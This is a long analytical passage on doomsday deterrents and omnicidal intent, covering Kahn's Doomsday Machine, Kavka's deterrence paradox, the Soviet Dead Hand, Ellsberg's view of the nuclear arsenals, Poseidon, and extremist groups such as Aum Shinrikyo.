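Kahn starts from the premise that a deterrent must be judged by both how often it fails and what happens when it does. When a Doomsday Machine fails, it kills "too many people and kills them too automatically", with no chance for anyone to intervene.

Replacing the computer with a switch controlled by leaders would let humans decide whether to set off the machine, but Kahn thought it would still not be controllable enough. He argued that neither the United States nor NATO would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world, and that the Soviet Union might not either. Finally, he believed that if most decision-makers had to choose between near-surrender, a large risk of surprise attack and a Doomsday Machine,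 they would take one of the first two.

Some invented numbers show how the first two premises work together:

*Expected deaths per year = yearly chance of failure × deaths if deterrence fails*

Suppose ordinary deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, and the resulting war would kill 300 million people. The expected toll is 3 million deaths a year. Now suppose a Doomsday Machine is so frightening that it cuts the chance of failure to 0.2 percent, but a failure would kill 3 billion people, roughly the world's population in 1960. The expected toll doubles to 6 million deaths a year, even though war is five times less likely.

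The machine multiplies the deaths if deterrence fails by ten, so it would save lives on average only if it made that failure more than ten times less likely. Kahn wrote that even people who expected deterrence to work might hesitate to make it more reliable if this raised the possible casualties tenfold and put one or two billion people at risk.

A low yearly risk also adds up. If the yearly chances stayed constant for fifty years, ordinary deterrence would have about a 40 percent chance of failing at least once, and the machine about a 10 percent chance. Someone might reasonably prefer the machine if the two failures were equally bad, but most of the world's people would survive a failure of ordinary deterrence, whereas the machine would kill everyone. Counting only deaths understates how much worse the machine's failure would be, because it leaves out the generations who would never be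 born.

### Where the premises are weak

A government that counted only its own citizens' deaths would get a different result and buy the machine. Suppose an ordinary war would kill 100 million of the 180 million Americans, and the machine would kill all of them. At the same chances of failure, the expected toll is 1 million Americans a year without the machine and 360,000 with it.

Kahn's case therefore depends on caring about foreigners, or at least about how they would respond. He did care about them, and according to Wohlstetter he warned against threatening neutral countries with near annihilation, because perhaps two-thirds of the world's people did not feel that the quarrel was theirs. There was also a selfish reason to consider how foreigners would respond. Kahn thought many people would see building a Doomsday Machine as the most provocative act possible short of an attack, and some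 would see it as worse than an attack. An enemy might strike before the machine was finished, so building it could raise the risk of war while it still gave no protection.

Building the machine secretly would not solve the problem for long, because it can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has switched its machine on but not yet announced it, and the world ends as a result.

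There is some evidence that people judge deterrents by their failures, as Kahn thought they should. Wohlstetter reports finding that most people preferred a system that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack over one that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 percent risk of accidental war. He gives no numbers, so this is weak evidence about the public and weaker still about governments. It does suggest that people particularly dislike the idea of their own weapons killing them by mistake.

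The objection that the machine gives a few individuals too much power is harder to defend, because presidents and Soviet leaders could already kill hundreds of millions of people. Kahn answered that the West might accept a system capable of enormous damage if only a totally irrational use of it would cause that damage. A nuclear arsenal arguably fits that description, since a leader can fire one missile or none, while the Doomsday Machine cannot do limited damage. This difference is real, but it is reassuring only to the extent that leaders are rational.

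Kahn based his claim about governments' preferences mostly on the reactions of people he had talked to. He had been wary of discussing the machine, in case a colonel wrote a formal requirement for one. But apart from the scientists who were attracted to the idea, almost everyone rejected it. Senior officers thought the device did not look professional, and senior civilians liked it even less.

That is useful testimony from someone who knew the planners well. However, people can reject an idea in a lecture hall and think differently in a crisis, or after an enemy has built a Doomsday Machine. Kahn said the West would not let the Soviet Union blackmail it into accommodation by threatening to build one. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that most leaders would surrender before buying one. A government that would neither give in nor build its own machine would have few choices left, and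 some of them would be violent.

### Powers with less to lose

Kahn thought the two superpowers would not build the machine, partly because of morality, politics and practical men's dislike of a device aimed at their own people. His main other reason was that both were status quo powers, broadly satisfied with their position. The United States already had a great deal, and the Soviet Union also had much and expected to get more without taking excessive risks.

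The argument does not cover everyone. In the same chapter Kahn warned that other countries were becoming richer and technically more competent without becoming satisfied, and that one of them might have advanced weapons and be "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all". Wohlstetter says Kahn was thinking of China, which turned out to be more cautious than he feared. He thinks Iran, Pakistan and North Korea now fit the description. None of these countries is known to have built a doomsday machine, so dissatisfaction alone has not been enough to make a country build one.

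Two years later Kahn (1962), in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, described how a reckless government might use ordinary nuclear weapons to back an ultimatum, forcing its victim to either give way or start a nuclear war. Most governments would give way, so Kahn expected aggressors to create such choices on purpose. This threat is close to Szilard's, but its purpose is to gain something rather than to avoid defeat. Kahn also thought that a world full of nuclear weapons would suit fanatics and megalomaniacs, and that private groups might obtain the weapons if prices fell far enough.

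A desperate or ambitious government might therefore want the power to threaten everyone. But dissatisfaction makes leaders more willing to risk extinction without making them want it.

Szilard's story suggests another limit to Kahn's argument: a status quo power can stop being one, sometimes quickly. Russia might have been quite satisfied with its position at the start of the war in that story, and it became desperate only by losing. But a country facing defeat has little time or money for an enormous new project, and a secure country that has both has little reason to begin one. The danger is greatest if a secure country prepares the weapon in case it ever becomes desperate, and governments justify many weapons on similar grounds.

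### Intending what one does not want to do

Brown's doubt about Szilard's threat applies to nuclear retaliation in general. Retaliation cannot restore a country that an attack has already destroyed. Kahn wrote that a president whose anger had cooled would see that revenge might make less sense than making the best of a bad situation. An enemy who foresees this has less reason to be deterred.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that having fewer options, or even being irrational, can help in a conflict. A small country may deter a large one from invading if its people would fight to the death, even though fighting would be suicidal once the invasion came. A defender who commits to a threat by giving up the ability to back down can make it believable, and so may never have to carry it out.

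In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) asked what this does to the defender's intentions. He imagined a nuclear power that can prevent an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It is confident that a sincere threat will work, and fears that spies or leaks would expose a bluff. It also knows that retaliation would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might even add enough fallout to destroy the human race.

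Kavka called this a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions. First, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust offence. Second, that intention would very probably prevent the offence. Third, the threatened harm is about as great as the harm from the offence, or smaller. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

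The usual moral view is that intending to do wrong is itself wrong, even if the occasion never arises. Someone who fully intends to kill a neighbour at the next insult is a bad person even if the neighbour stays polite. Kavka argued that deterrent intentions can be an exception because they affect what other people do. If the intention works, it prevents the event that would have led to the killing, so it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

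Deterrent intentions are also psychologically unusual. People normally intend to do something because they want to do it or want something it will bring. A defender who forms a deterrent intention wants to *have* the intention, because having it prevents an attack. The defender may have no desire to retaliate and a strong desire not to, but accepts a risk of having to do so if deterrence fails.

A good and rational person may be unable to form the intention to retaliate, even if forming it would do great good. To intend something rationally, a person must see adequate reasons for doing it, and this defender sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. Willpower or a promise would not change those reasons. Kavka concluded that the defender might have to become a worse person on purpose, perhaps through re-education, until revenge seemed more important than innocent lives. Kavka found it paradoxical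 that morality could require this.

Two other solutions don't require changing the defender's character. The defender can put retaliation in the hands of people who are eager for revenge, or build a machine that retaliates automatically. Kahn's device is an extreme version of the second. Once the machine is on, nobody has to want or intend revenge when the bombs fall. The decision that matters comes earlier, when someone chooses to build the machine, hoping it will never go off.

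Anthony Kenny and others held that nuclear deterrence is immoral because it includes a conditional intention to kill innocent people, and Kavka replied that this assumes the principle in dispute. Against Kavka, David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it can be rational to carry it out. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains*, sided with Kavka on this, but agreed with Gauthier that only some cases of deterrence are paradoxical. Kroon, in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, describes a stricter view of reason, on which no rational agent could aim at senseless revenge. If that is right, a rational government could not sincerely threaten such revenge, though it could still bluff or build a machine.

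Bluffing may be common. Kavka expected few real cases to meet all his conditions, because a defender can often deter an enemy without intending to carry out the threat. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom VQR quotes, thought nuclear deterrence worked largely because of a "lurking fear" that it might fail in a great crisis. On his account, leaders hold back because they cannot be sure what would happen, whatever the other side intends. Szilard's threat relies on the same uncertainty.

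### Whether anyone had the intent

If "intent" means wanting everyone dead, Kahn's testimony supports the claim that the superpowers' decision-makers had none. But this cannot explain why they did not build a Doomsday Machine, because a government could build one without wanting everyone dead. The machine would have appealed most to a government that badly wanted its people to live and was too impressed by the strength of the threat. The better explanation is that, for countries with much to lose, the machine's risks outweighed its value as a deterrent. It would have provoked the enemy, and there would have been no way to limit the damage if it failed.

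Intent in the broader sense, which covers threats and accepted risks, was much less rare. A government that sincerely planned massive retaliation and believed, like Kavka's imaginary nation, that the fallout might destroy the human race accepted some risk of extinction for the sake of deterrence. This was true even if the belief was mistaken, as later research suggests it probably was. The Soviet Dead Hand, a partial counterpart to Kahn's machine, was likewise meant to make retaliation certain. An analyst who looked only for people who hated humanity would have overlooked these governments and the desperate Russians in Szilard's story.

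## What was built: the Dead Hand and the nuclear arsenals

The Soviet Union built the Dead Hand, a system for retaliating after its leaders were dead. It would have fired whatever ordinary missiles had survived an attack and, unlike Kahn's machine, had no special device for killing everyone. The harm it could do to the rest of the world therefore depended on the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

### How the system worked

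Soviet planners feared a decapitation strike, an attack that would kill the country's leaders and cut their communications before they could order retaliation. From the 1970s they prepared reserve command posts and backup channels for sending orders. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Pavel Podvig, 2026) outlines how these would have worked together.

Once the early-warning system detected an attack, the leadership could issue a preliminary command. This would not launch anything, but it would allow the command posts to transmit a launch order, which they would then wait for the leadership to give. If they lost contact with the leadership and had firm evidence of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, they could issue the order themselves. According to Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), detected explosions still appear to be a necessary condition for Russian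 retaliation, so a false radar alarm should not be enough.

Strictly, Perimeter is the name of one part of this arrangement, a set of command missiles that carry radio equipment instead of warheads. They would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order directly to the surviving forces. Missiles in silos would then launch without any action by their crews. Many writers use "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" interchangeably for the whole arrangement, which probably explains some of the disagreement about how automatic it was.

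On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing remarkable. In fact the first was relaying a launch order to the second. Bruce Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, revealed this nine years later, after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system. It entered service in January 1985, according to Mikhail Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*

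### Who would have given the order

The people who worked on the system disagree about whether a human had to make the final decision. Much of their testimony comes from interviews that BDM, a Pentagon contractor, conducted as the Cold War ended.

General Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the Soviet General Staff on doctrine, said the Soviet Union had explored an automatic version, in which sensors would launch the command missiles when they registered a nuclear attack. He said the military considered such systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and stopped developing them. But *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (William Burr and Svetlana Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several other interviewees said the military had deployed the automatic trigger but would switch it on only in a crisis.

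General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told interviewers in December 1992 that a system then in place would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, even if every leader and command centre were gone. When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was not on. The interview is in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

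Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines and colleagues in 1993 that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger. He said his institute's director and a senior party official approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". If Surikov was right, Korobushin had helped to stop the device that he described as working.

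Surikov seems the better witness on this point, because he was admitting that his own design had failed. Korobushin had a reason to exaggerate, because he brought up the Dead Hand while arguing that an American plan to target the Soviet leadership would have been futile. Still, both men were speaking from memory about secret work, and either may have known only part of it.

Blair's account falls between these two. He wrote that a small team had to be present to carry out certain mechanical procedures, and that the rest was "totally automated". *The Dead Hand* (2009), a history by the journalist David Hoffman, describes duty officers in a deep bunker who would have had to decide whether to launch. Blair's team and Hoffman's officers may well be the same people, in which case the accounts differ on how much discretion they had. Khodorkovsky reports that Blair's source, Colonel Valery Yarynich,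 later clarified that people in a protected command post would make the final decision.

The best evidence that no fully automated retaliatory system was running by 1985 is a document from that year, which Podvig discussed on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Communist Party department for military industry, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for such a system, which the top leadership would have activated in a crisis. He is unlikely to have written this if one were already running. His complaint also shows that the idea still had a senior advocate after the rejection that Danilevich and Surikov described.

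According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), planners considered a version in which the command missiles, once activated, would launch unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. They abandoned it because they might be unable to stop the process. This reason is close to Kahn's objection to a machine that nobody can control.

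### Does the officer in the bunker matter?

Podvig doubts that it matters much whether an officer turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal goes straight to the launch circuit. An obedient officer with instructions to launch once certain conditions are met does what the circuit would do. Podvig worries more about the assessment of early warnings, which the United States and Russia have both partly automated and where a mistake could start the whole sequence.

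But officers don't always obey. Podvig, citing Yarynich's book, recounts that the Rocket Forces' command centre once issued a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division went through the procedures. The others did nothing because they recognised the error, which an electronic circuit would not have detected.

The incident is encouraging, but it happened in peacetime in the 1970s, when a sudden order to prepare for nuclear war must have looked odd. Officers in a bunker who had lost contact with Moscow and detected nuclear explosions would have had much less reason for doubt. Their discretion was probably most useful against a technical fault and least useful after a real but limited attack, when stopping a launch might have mattered most.

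Korobushin's statement that the system would be on only in a crisis also gives limited reassurance. Vitalii Kataev, a party official in the same interview, said the Central Committee's defence department had considered the early 1980s a crisis and "a pre-wartime period", and had arranged night shifts. If leaders had applied the same standard to an automatic trigger, they might have left it on for years.

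### The bunker in the Urals

In September 2026 three news organisations reported on a large expansion of Object 1335, a command bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on Russian procurement records. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers.

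Podvig accepts that the upgrade happened but rejects the word "reactivated", because Russia had never switched anything off. The bunker is one of several reserve command posts, and he sees no sign that its function has changed. He also thinks a command system that can survive an attack is a normal part of running a nuclear force, not a symptom of paranoia.

Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who worked on the upgrade, wrote that the system could now operate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Khodorkovsky explains that a person makes the final decision in the automated mode. In the automatic mode, once the leadership has switched it on and the conditions are met, the missiles can launch without a further decision.

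In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not" respond automatically. Twenty years later he wrote that the automatic mode was not entirely new and that the capability had existed in the 1980s. Both statements can be true only if the Soviet Union had the technical means but did not operate the system that way. Khalin's remark likewise shows, at most, what the equipment can do. Outsiders do not know whether Russia plans to use the automatic mode, who could activate it, or what orders the officers in the bunker have. The Soviet record is of little help because the evidence on past nuclear incidents is, according to Podvig (2025), fragmentary and drawn mostly from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

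### A deterrent that nobody had heard of

The obvious purpose of the Dead Hand was to ensure that an enemy could not escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership.

The other stated purpose was to take pressure off the leaders. Missiles from a nearby submarine would have left them barely thirteen minutes' warning, and a leader who expected to lose the power to retaliate would have been tempted to launch on an uncertain alarm. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) cites an argument by the journalist Nicholas Thompson that Perimeter was meant to stop overeager leaders from firing too soon. On this account, the partly automatic system made accidental war less likely because leaders could wait to see whether an attack was real, knowing the missiles would still launch if it was.

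Whether the Dead Hand reassured Soviet leaders is less clear. Podvig says their main plan from the early 1970s was to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Korobushin said the forces planned to launch before the enemy's missiles arrived. Surikov said the basic posture was to strike first if war seemed imminent, because knowledgeable people did not trust Soviet missiles and communications to survive. If those people still felt this distrust after 1985, the Dead Hand had not given them the confidence to wait.

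The main objection to the system is the one in *Dr. Strangelove*, that a secret deterrent deters no one. Smith notes that neither George Shultz, a former secretary of state, nor James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, had heard of it when Thompson asked them. A speaker quoted in Daily Kos (2009) calls the secrecy a dangerous mistake. Belyakov had seen the problem and added in brackets in his memorandum that the Soviet Union should notify the adversary.

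The objection is right about deterrence, but a system that only Soviet leaders knew about could still reassure them. The Soviet Union also still had a deterrent in its thousands of missiles, which the United States knew about and expected to survive in part. But the United States did not learn that those missiles could still be used if the Soviet leadership were killed, so American planners continued to treat the leadership as a worthwhile target.

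Russia no longer hides the system. In September 2026 Colonel Mikhail Khodarenok, a military commentator, told the state news service Vesti that Perimeter would launch Russia's nuclear forces if an enemy had struck Russia and the country's leaders were out of contact (Тюлюбаева 2026, *Эксперт Ходаренок объяснил, в чем предназначение российской системы "Периметр"*). He presented this as proof that any attack on the leadership would bring retaliation, a message the Soviet Union had neglected to send.

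### The American solution

The United States faced the same problem and solved it mainly by giving more people the authority to launch. Blair wrote that American commanders could order nuclear retaliation if they had lost contact with the national authorities and there were signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, conditions much like those that would trigger the Soviet system. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, and in 1993 Blair presumed they were still in force.

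Daniel Ellsberg, better known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a young RAND analyst around 1960. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he recounts learning that President Eisenhower had secretly authorised senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach Washington, and that some of them had passed similar authority to their subordinates. Radio contact across the Pacific failed so often that a commander might be out of touch with Washington on an ordinary day.

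The American system of advance delegation kept a human decision at every stage, but it spread that decision among officers whom no president had chosen for the purpose. It was always in force, whereas the Soviet command posts gained their authority only after a preliminary command. This gave it better protection against a surprise attack but made it more vulnerable to a single reckless or mistaken officer. Another defect, which it shared with the Dead Hand, was that the government kept the details secret from the enemy the system was supposed to deter.

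Both governments reluctantly gave up some control of their weapons because they thought an enemy might otherwise escape retaliation for a first strike.

### Ellsberg's argument

Ellsberg argues that the United States and the Soviet Union each built the Doomsday Machine that Kahn, his former colleague, had called hypothetical, though neither country called it that. He means each country's entire system of weapons, warning sensors, war plans, delegated authority and trained crews. If either side had launched a large attack, the other would have launched one too, and the combined effects might have killed nearly everyone.

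In 1961 the White House sent the Joint Chiefs of Staff a question drafted by Ellsberg, asking how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if the United States carried out its plans for general war. They answered that 275 million would die at first, rising to 325 million within six months. Deaths in Eastern Europe, and from fallout in neighbouring and allied countries, brought the total to about 600 million, a fifth of the world's population. That total included only deaths from the American attack, not from any Soviet reply.

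The planners had left out deaths from fire because they found them hard to calculate, so they also left out the smoke. In 1983 scientists published the first studies of nuclear winter. Ellsberg concludes from this research that for decades the superpowers had been able to starve most of humanity without anyone in Washington knowing it.

Ellsberg knew many of the officials who produced the 1961 figures, and thought them capable, mostly likeable people who believed they were preventing a war. He blamed the size of the arsenals on causes such as the hope of limiting damage by destroying Soviet weapons first, rivalry between the armed services, promises to allies and the interests of weapons manufacturers.

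According to Burr and Savranskaya's documents, the first integrated American war plan, which took effect in 1961, targeted 1,043 separate points. The high command had asked for at least a 75 percent chance of getting a weapon to each target, but the planners achieved an average of 85 percent, which required more weapons. They also tried to limit fallout over allied and satellite countries, but the plan would still have produced more radiation than the Joint Chiefs' limits allowed.

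The Soviet side had a comparable problem. Former officials told BDM that the defence industry delivered more weapons than the armed forces had asked for, and that industry officials objected to calls for fewer missiles because cuts would cause unemployment. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely convinced that industry had so much influence. But if the former officials were even partly right, the Soviet Union made some of its nuclear missiles to keep factories open.

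### Would the arsenals have killed nearly everyone?

Ellsberg's claim about motives is better supported than his claim about effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, mostly from famine, which would still leave around 3 billion people alive. Vermeer's team expected some people to survive even if every existing warhead were launched.

So today's arsenals fall short of a doomsday weapon. They were larger when Ellsberg worked on them and larger still in the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads, compared with some 12,000 now. A war then might have come closer to his description, but it would not necessarily have been six times worse, because extra warheads aimed at the same cities add little smoke. Nobody can test these estimates, and much depends on how many cities burn and how well the survivors grow and share food.

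A government can choose to use only part of its arsenal, which Kahn's machine did not allow, but in practice this difference was once much smaller. The 1961 U.S. plan called for launching all available forces, and its sixteen options varied mainly with the amount of warning. The next plan allowed for as many as 4,000 courses of action. The Soviet Union continued to expect that any nuclear war would become a general one, although its officers did consider more limited replies.

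The evidence shows that governments built the means for an enormous catastrophe while dreading their use. In 1972 Soviet leaders took part in an exercise in which a hypothetical American attack had killed 80 million of their citizens. When officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button, he "trembled", according to a general who was there, and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Four years earlier, a Defence Ministry study had found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even by striking first.

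Soviet officers paid no attention to the environmental effects of nuclear war before the 1970s. They later came to recognise that it would drastically affect the climate. Until then, a global famine would have been entirely accidental, because the people planning the war did not know it could happen. Afterwards, at least some of them knowingly accepted the risk, although the missiles and the reasons for having them had hardly changed.

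The superpowers did not want extinction, yet they built arsenals that could kill billions. That makes it harder to argue that doomsday weapons went unbuilt because nobody wanted extinction. Usefulness explains the difference better than benevolence does, because the cobalt bomb and the gigaton bomb had no convincing military use, whereas each additional ordinary warhead had a target, a sponsor or a factory to make it.

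### Poseidon and the end of the limits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. That was still enough for the kind of war that worries climate scientists, but the treaty restrained the rivalry that had produced the arsenals of the 1980s.

Russia is testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 metres long that carries a nuclear warhead. President Vladimir Putin announced a successful test in October 2025. Thomas Nilsen reported in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (2026) that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry the torpedo, was on trials in the White Sea.

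Of the weapons now in development, Poseidon probably comes closest to the old proposals. The idea of a giant nuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s, when it was an alternative to missiles for delivering very heavy warheads, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026) on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). A slide shown on Russian television in 2015 gave Poseidon's purpose as damaging an enemy's coast and contaminating wide areas for a long time, which recalls Szilard's salted bombs.

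Poseidon has a target and a military purpose. A Russian expert quoted by Phoenix says that it would guarantee the destruction of any opponent's coast in a retaliatory strike, and that Russia could also use it against groups of warships. The expert had every reason to make the weapon sound formidable, but even if the claim is true, it describes a threat against particular countries. Like the Dead Hand, Poseidon is supposed to convince an enemy that Russia could always hit back. Experts expect the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030.

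## Groups that wished to end civilisation and lacked the means

The governments that built the great nuclear arsenals could have killed billions of people but dreaded doing so. A few small groups outside government have wanted destruction on that scale and lacked the means. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) studies violence that might cause extinction or a global collapse of civilisation, whether by groups or individuals. It concludes that the groups on record had ambitions far beyond their capability.

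Most of these groups said they expected or wanted some people to survive, which is a reason to doubt that they had the intent and lacked only the means.

### Motives and aims

Torres sorted the agents that might deliberately destroy humanity or civilisation into five types: superintelligent machines, "idiosyncratic actors" with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. Only some of these types are defined by motive, since a state or a machine could have almost any. Torres thought states unlikely to seek extinction, and included them mainly because a tyrannical world government might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The other three types are people who might want to kill everyone.

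Torres suspects that idiosyncratic actors may be the most numerous. One example is the pair of teenagers who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 and had planned to kill many more. Torres thinks they would have pressed a doomsday button if they had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the whole world. That is a very big assumption, and nothing in Torres's account suggests that their hatred extended that far.

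In 2010, James Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building near Washington and demanded that the channel broadcast programmes against having children. Torres thinks Lee would probably have pressed a button that sterilised everyone. Torres may be right, but Lee demanded the programmes because he still hoped to persuade an audience.

Most terrorists have goals they could not achieve if humanity died out. Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Torres applies the same reasoning to the Islamic State, which wanted to control the Middle East, but four months earlier had listed it among movements that advocated something like omnicide, because of its beliefs about a final battle. A movement can preach the end of the world and also want territory, so its doctrine is an unreliable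 guide to what it would do with a doomsday weapon.

In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) later also classified actors by aim. An actor might want to kill a large part of the human population, destroy civilisation, set off global violence or an apocalyptic war, or cause human extinction. One actor can have several of these aims, but many have only one as their ultimate goal. Torres considers aims largely independent of motives.

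Radical environmentalists have similar motives, but between them they have had all of these aims except war. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, said he would sacrifice himself to press a button that would kill millions of people. Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, wanted to bring down industrial society but leave the species alive. The Gaia Liberation Front called for removing all humans from the planet. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement also thinks the Earth would be better off without people, but it rejects violence and coercion.

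Members of that last group want humanity to die out, but they threaten nobody, so an analyst should ask about methods as well as aims.

### Three ideologies

Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three ideologies that could most plausibly lead a group to seek the end of humanity or civilisation. Followers of one, which they call cathartic utopianism, believe that the present world is corrupt and that a better one can come only after it is destroyed. Many wait for God or some other outside force to destroy it. The danger comes from the minority who believe they must start the destruction themselves.

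Kallenborn and Ackerman's examples include Aum Shinrikyo and Heaven's Gate, an American religious group that believed in visiting aliens. Thirty-nine of its members killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft. They believed the Earth was about to be "recycled", but they did not try to kill anyone else. Torres found no notable group that had combined mass suicide with a wish to kill everybody else.

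Extreme environmentalists, the second source of such groups, believe that humans or their civilisation must be eliminated so that the rest of nature can flourish. This belief draws on deep ecology, which holds that other living things have value of their own, sometimes equal to or greater than that of people. As with the utopians, only some of them want everyone dead, and Kaczynski's sympathisers would accept a return to the Stone Age.

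The remaining ideology is strong negative utilitarianism, the moral view that the overriding duty is to minimise suffering. A follower might conclude that killing everyone would be kind, because no people would be left to suffer. The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this as an objection to the view in 1958 and called the imaginary person who acted on it a "benevolent world-exploder".

Many utopians expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild the world, while others accept that everyone will die but trust that something immortal will remain. Some of the environmentalists want every human gone, and others want only to end civilisation. Strong negative utilitarianism, taken to this extreme, allows no survivors. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no group that had explicitly adopted it as its platform. They include it because the conclusion follows from the premise. That is weaker evidence than a group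 that has tried to act on it, because most people who find that a moral theory requires them to kill everyone presumably reject the theory.

### The need for accomplices

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among some 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. The wish is therefore not rare enough for its rarity alone to be reassuring. Some of these people may be suicidally depressed, others may have delusions of being told to end the world, and others may hold beliefs that make sense only to them.

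They argue, reassuringly, that one person would find it much harder to cause such harm than a group would. But a group's members usually have to share its purpose. People sometimes join ordinary terrorist groups out of family loyalty, love or a taste for excitement, but these motives are unlikely to make anyone accept the destruction of the world. The group therefore needs a shared ideology, and few ideologies lead people to accept that.

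Some invented numbers show how strong this filter could be. Suppose one person in a million wants to end the world. That makes 8,000 people. If each of them knows 500 others, drawn at random from the world's population, the expected number who know somebody with the same wish is:

*8,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4*

Nearly all of the 8,000 would have to work alone or reveal their plans to someone who would probably be horrified. But people with extreme beliefs look for each other rather than meeting at random, and the internet has made the search easier. An ideology also gives them a name to search for, which is one reason Kallenborn and Ackerman concentrate on ideologies. Ideologies help the police too, who can watch a movement more easily than they can find a lone person with a private obsession.

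One weakness of the argument is its assumption that members must share the purpose. A leader can recruit followers for one reason and use them for another, telling each of them very little. Kallenborn and Ackerman allow for this by saying that members need a common motive "in most cases", but the exceptions may include the most capable groups, because large organisations can more easily divide work and keep secrets.

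The filter works only while the task needs several people, so it would weaken if a tool let one person do the work of a team. The argument about motives therefore depends partly on capability.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga class in Tokyo. Its teacher, Asahara Shoko, turned it into a religion that combined Buddhist, Hindu and Christian ideas, with himself as its supreme authority. It recruited mainly young people, including some science graduates, and urged the most committed to leave their families and hand over their property. These donations and businesses such as computer shops made the group rich.

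Aum took the idea of Armageddon from Christianity and expected it to come as a third world war. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, Asahara became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to bring the catastrophe about. This change from waiting for the end to trying to cause it makes this kind of belief dangerous. Asahara did not have to persuade anyone else first, because the group's teaching came from him alone.

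In November 1989, members of Aum murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. Asahara and 24 followers stood for Japan's parliament the following February, and all of them lost. Kallenborn and Ackerman say that Aum turned to violence after this defeat, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the murders came first. The group went on to seek chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and a machine for causing earthquakes.

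On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, injuring thousands of people. Torres gives the death toll as 12, and Kallenborn and Ackerman as 13. Later counts are usually 14, because a woman severely disabled by the attack died in 2020.

Aum was clearly willing to kill on an enormous scale, but that does not show that it wanted human extinction. Torres quotes its teaching that the survivors of Armageddon would be people with "great karma" and those under the group's protection. Asahara expected to be among them. *Existential Terrorism* describes him as a future "New Christ", and the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* likewise describes him emerging from the wreckage as a new Jesus Christ. Extinction would have defeated his purpose because it would have left him no followers.

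In Torres's later classification, Aum's aim was an apocalyptic war. The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group, describes it as a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. If so, the plan was out of date by the time of the subway attack, because the Soviet Union had dissolved more than three years earlier. The attack probably had a narrower purpose, since Japanese courts concluded that Asahara ordered it to disrupt a police raid the group expected.

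Aum's intentions were still dangerous. Nobody who started a world war could have ensured that it spared the people with great karma. Torres warns that an attacker who wants something short of extinction could cause it by misjudging the consequences. If Aum had made that mistake, it would have caused extinction while trying to kill most, but not all, of humanity.

Aum is also the clearest exception to the argument about accomplices, because Asahara did not have to recruit thousands of people who wanted an apocalyptic war. Most of Aum's thousands of members had joined for spiritual reasons and knew nothing about the plans for the attack, but their money and labour supported a small inner circle. The circle still needed specialists who would knowingly take part in murder, and it found them.

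### RISE and the Gaia Liberation Front

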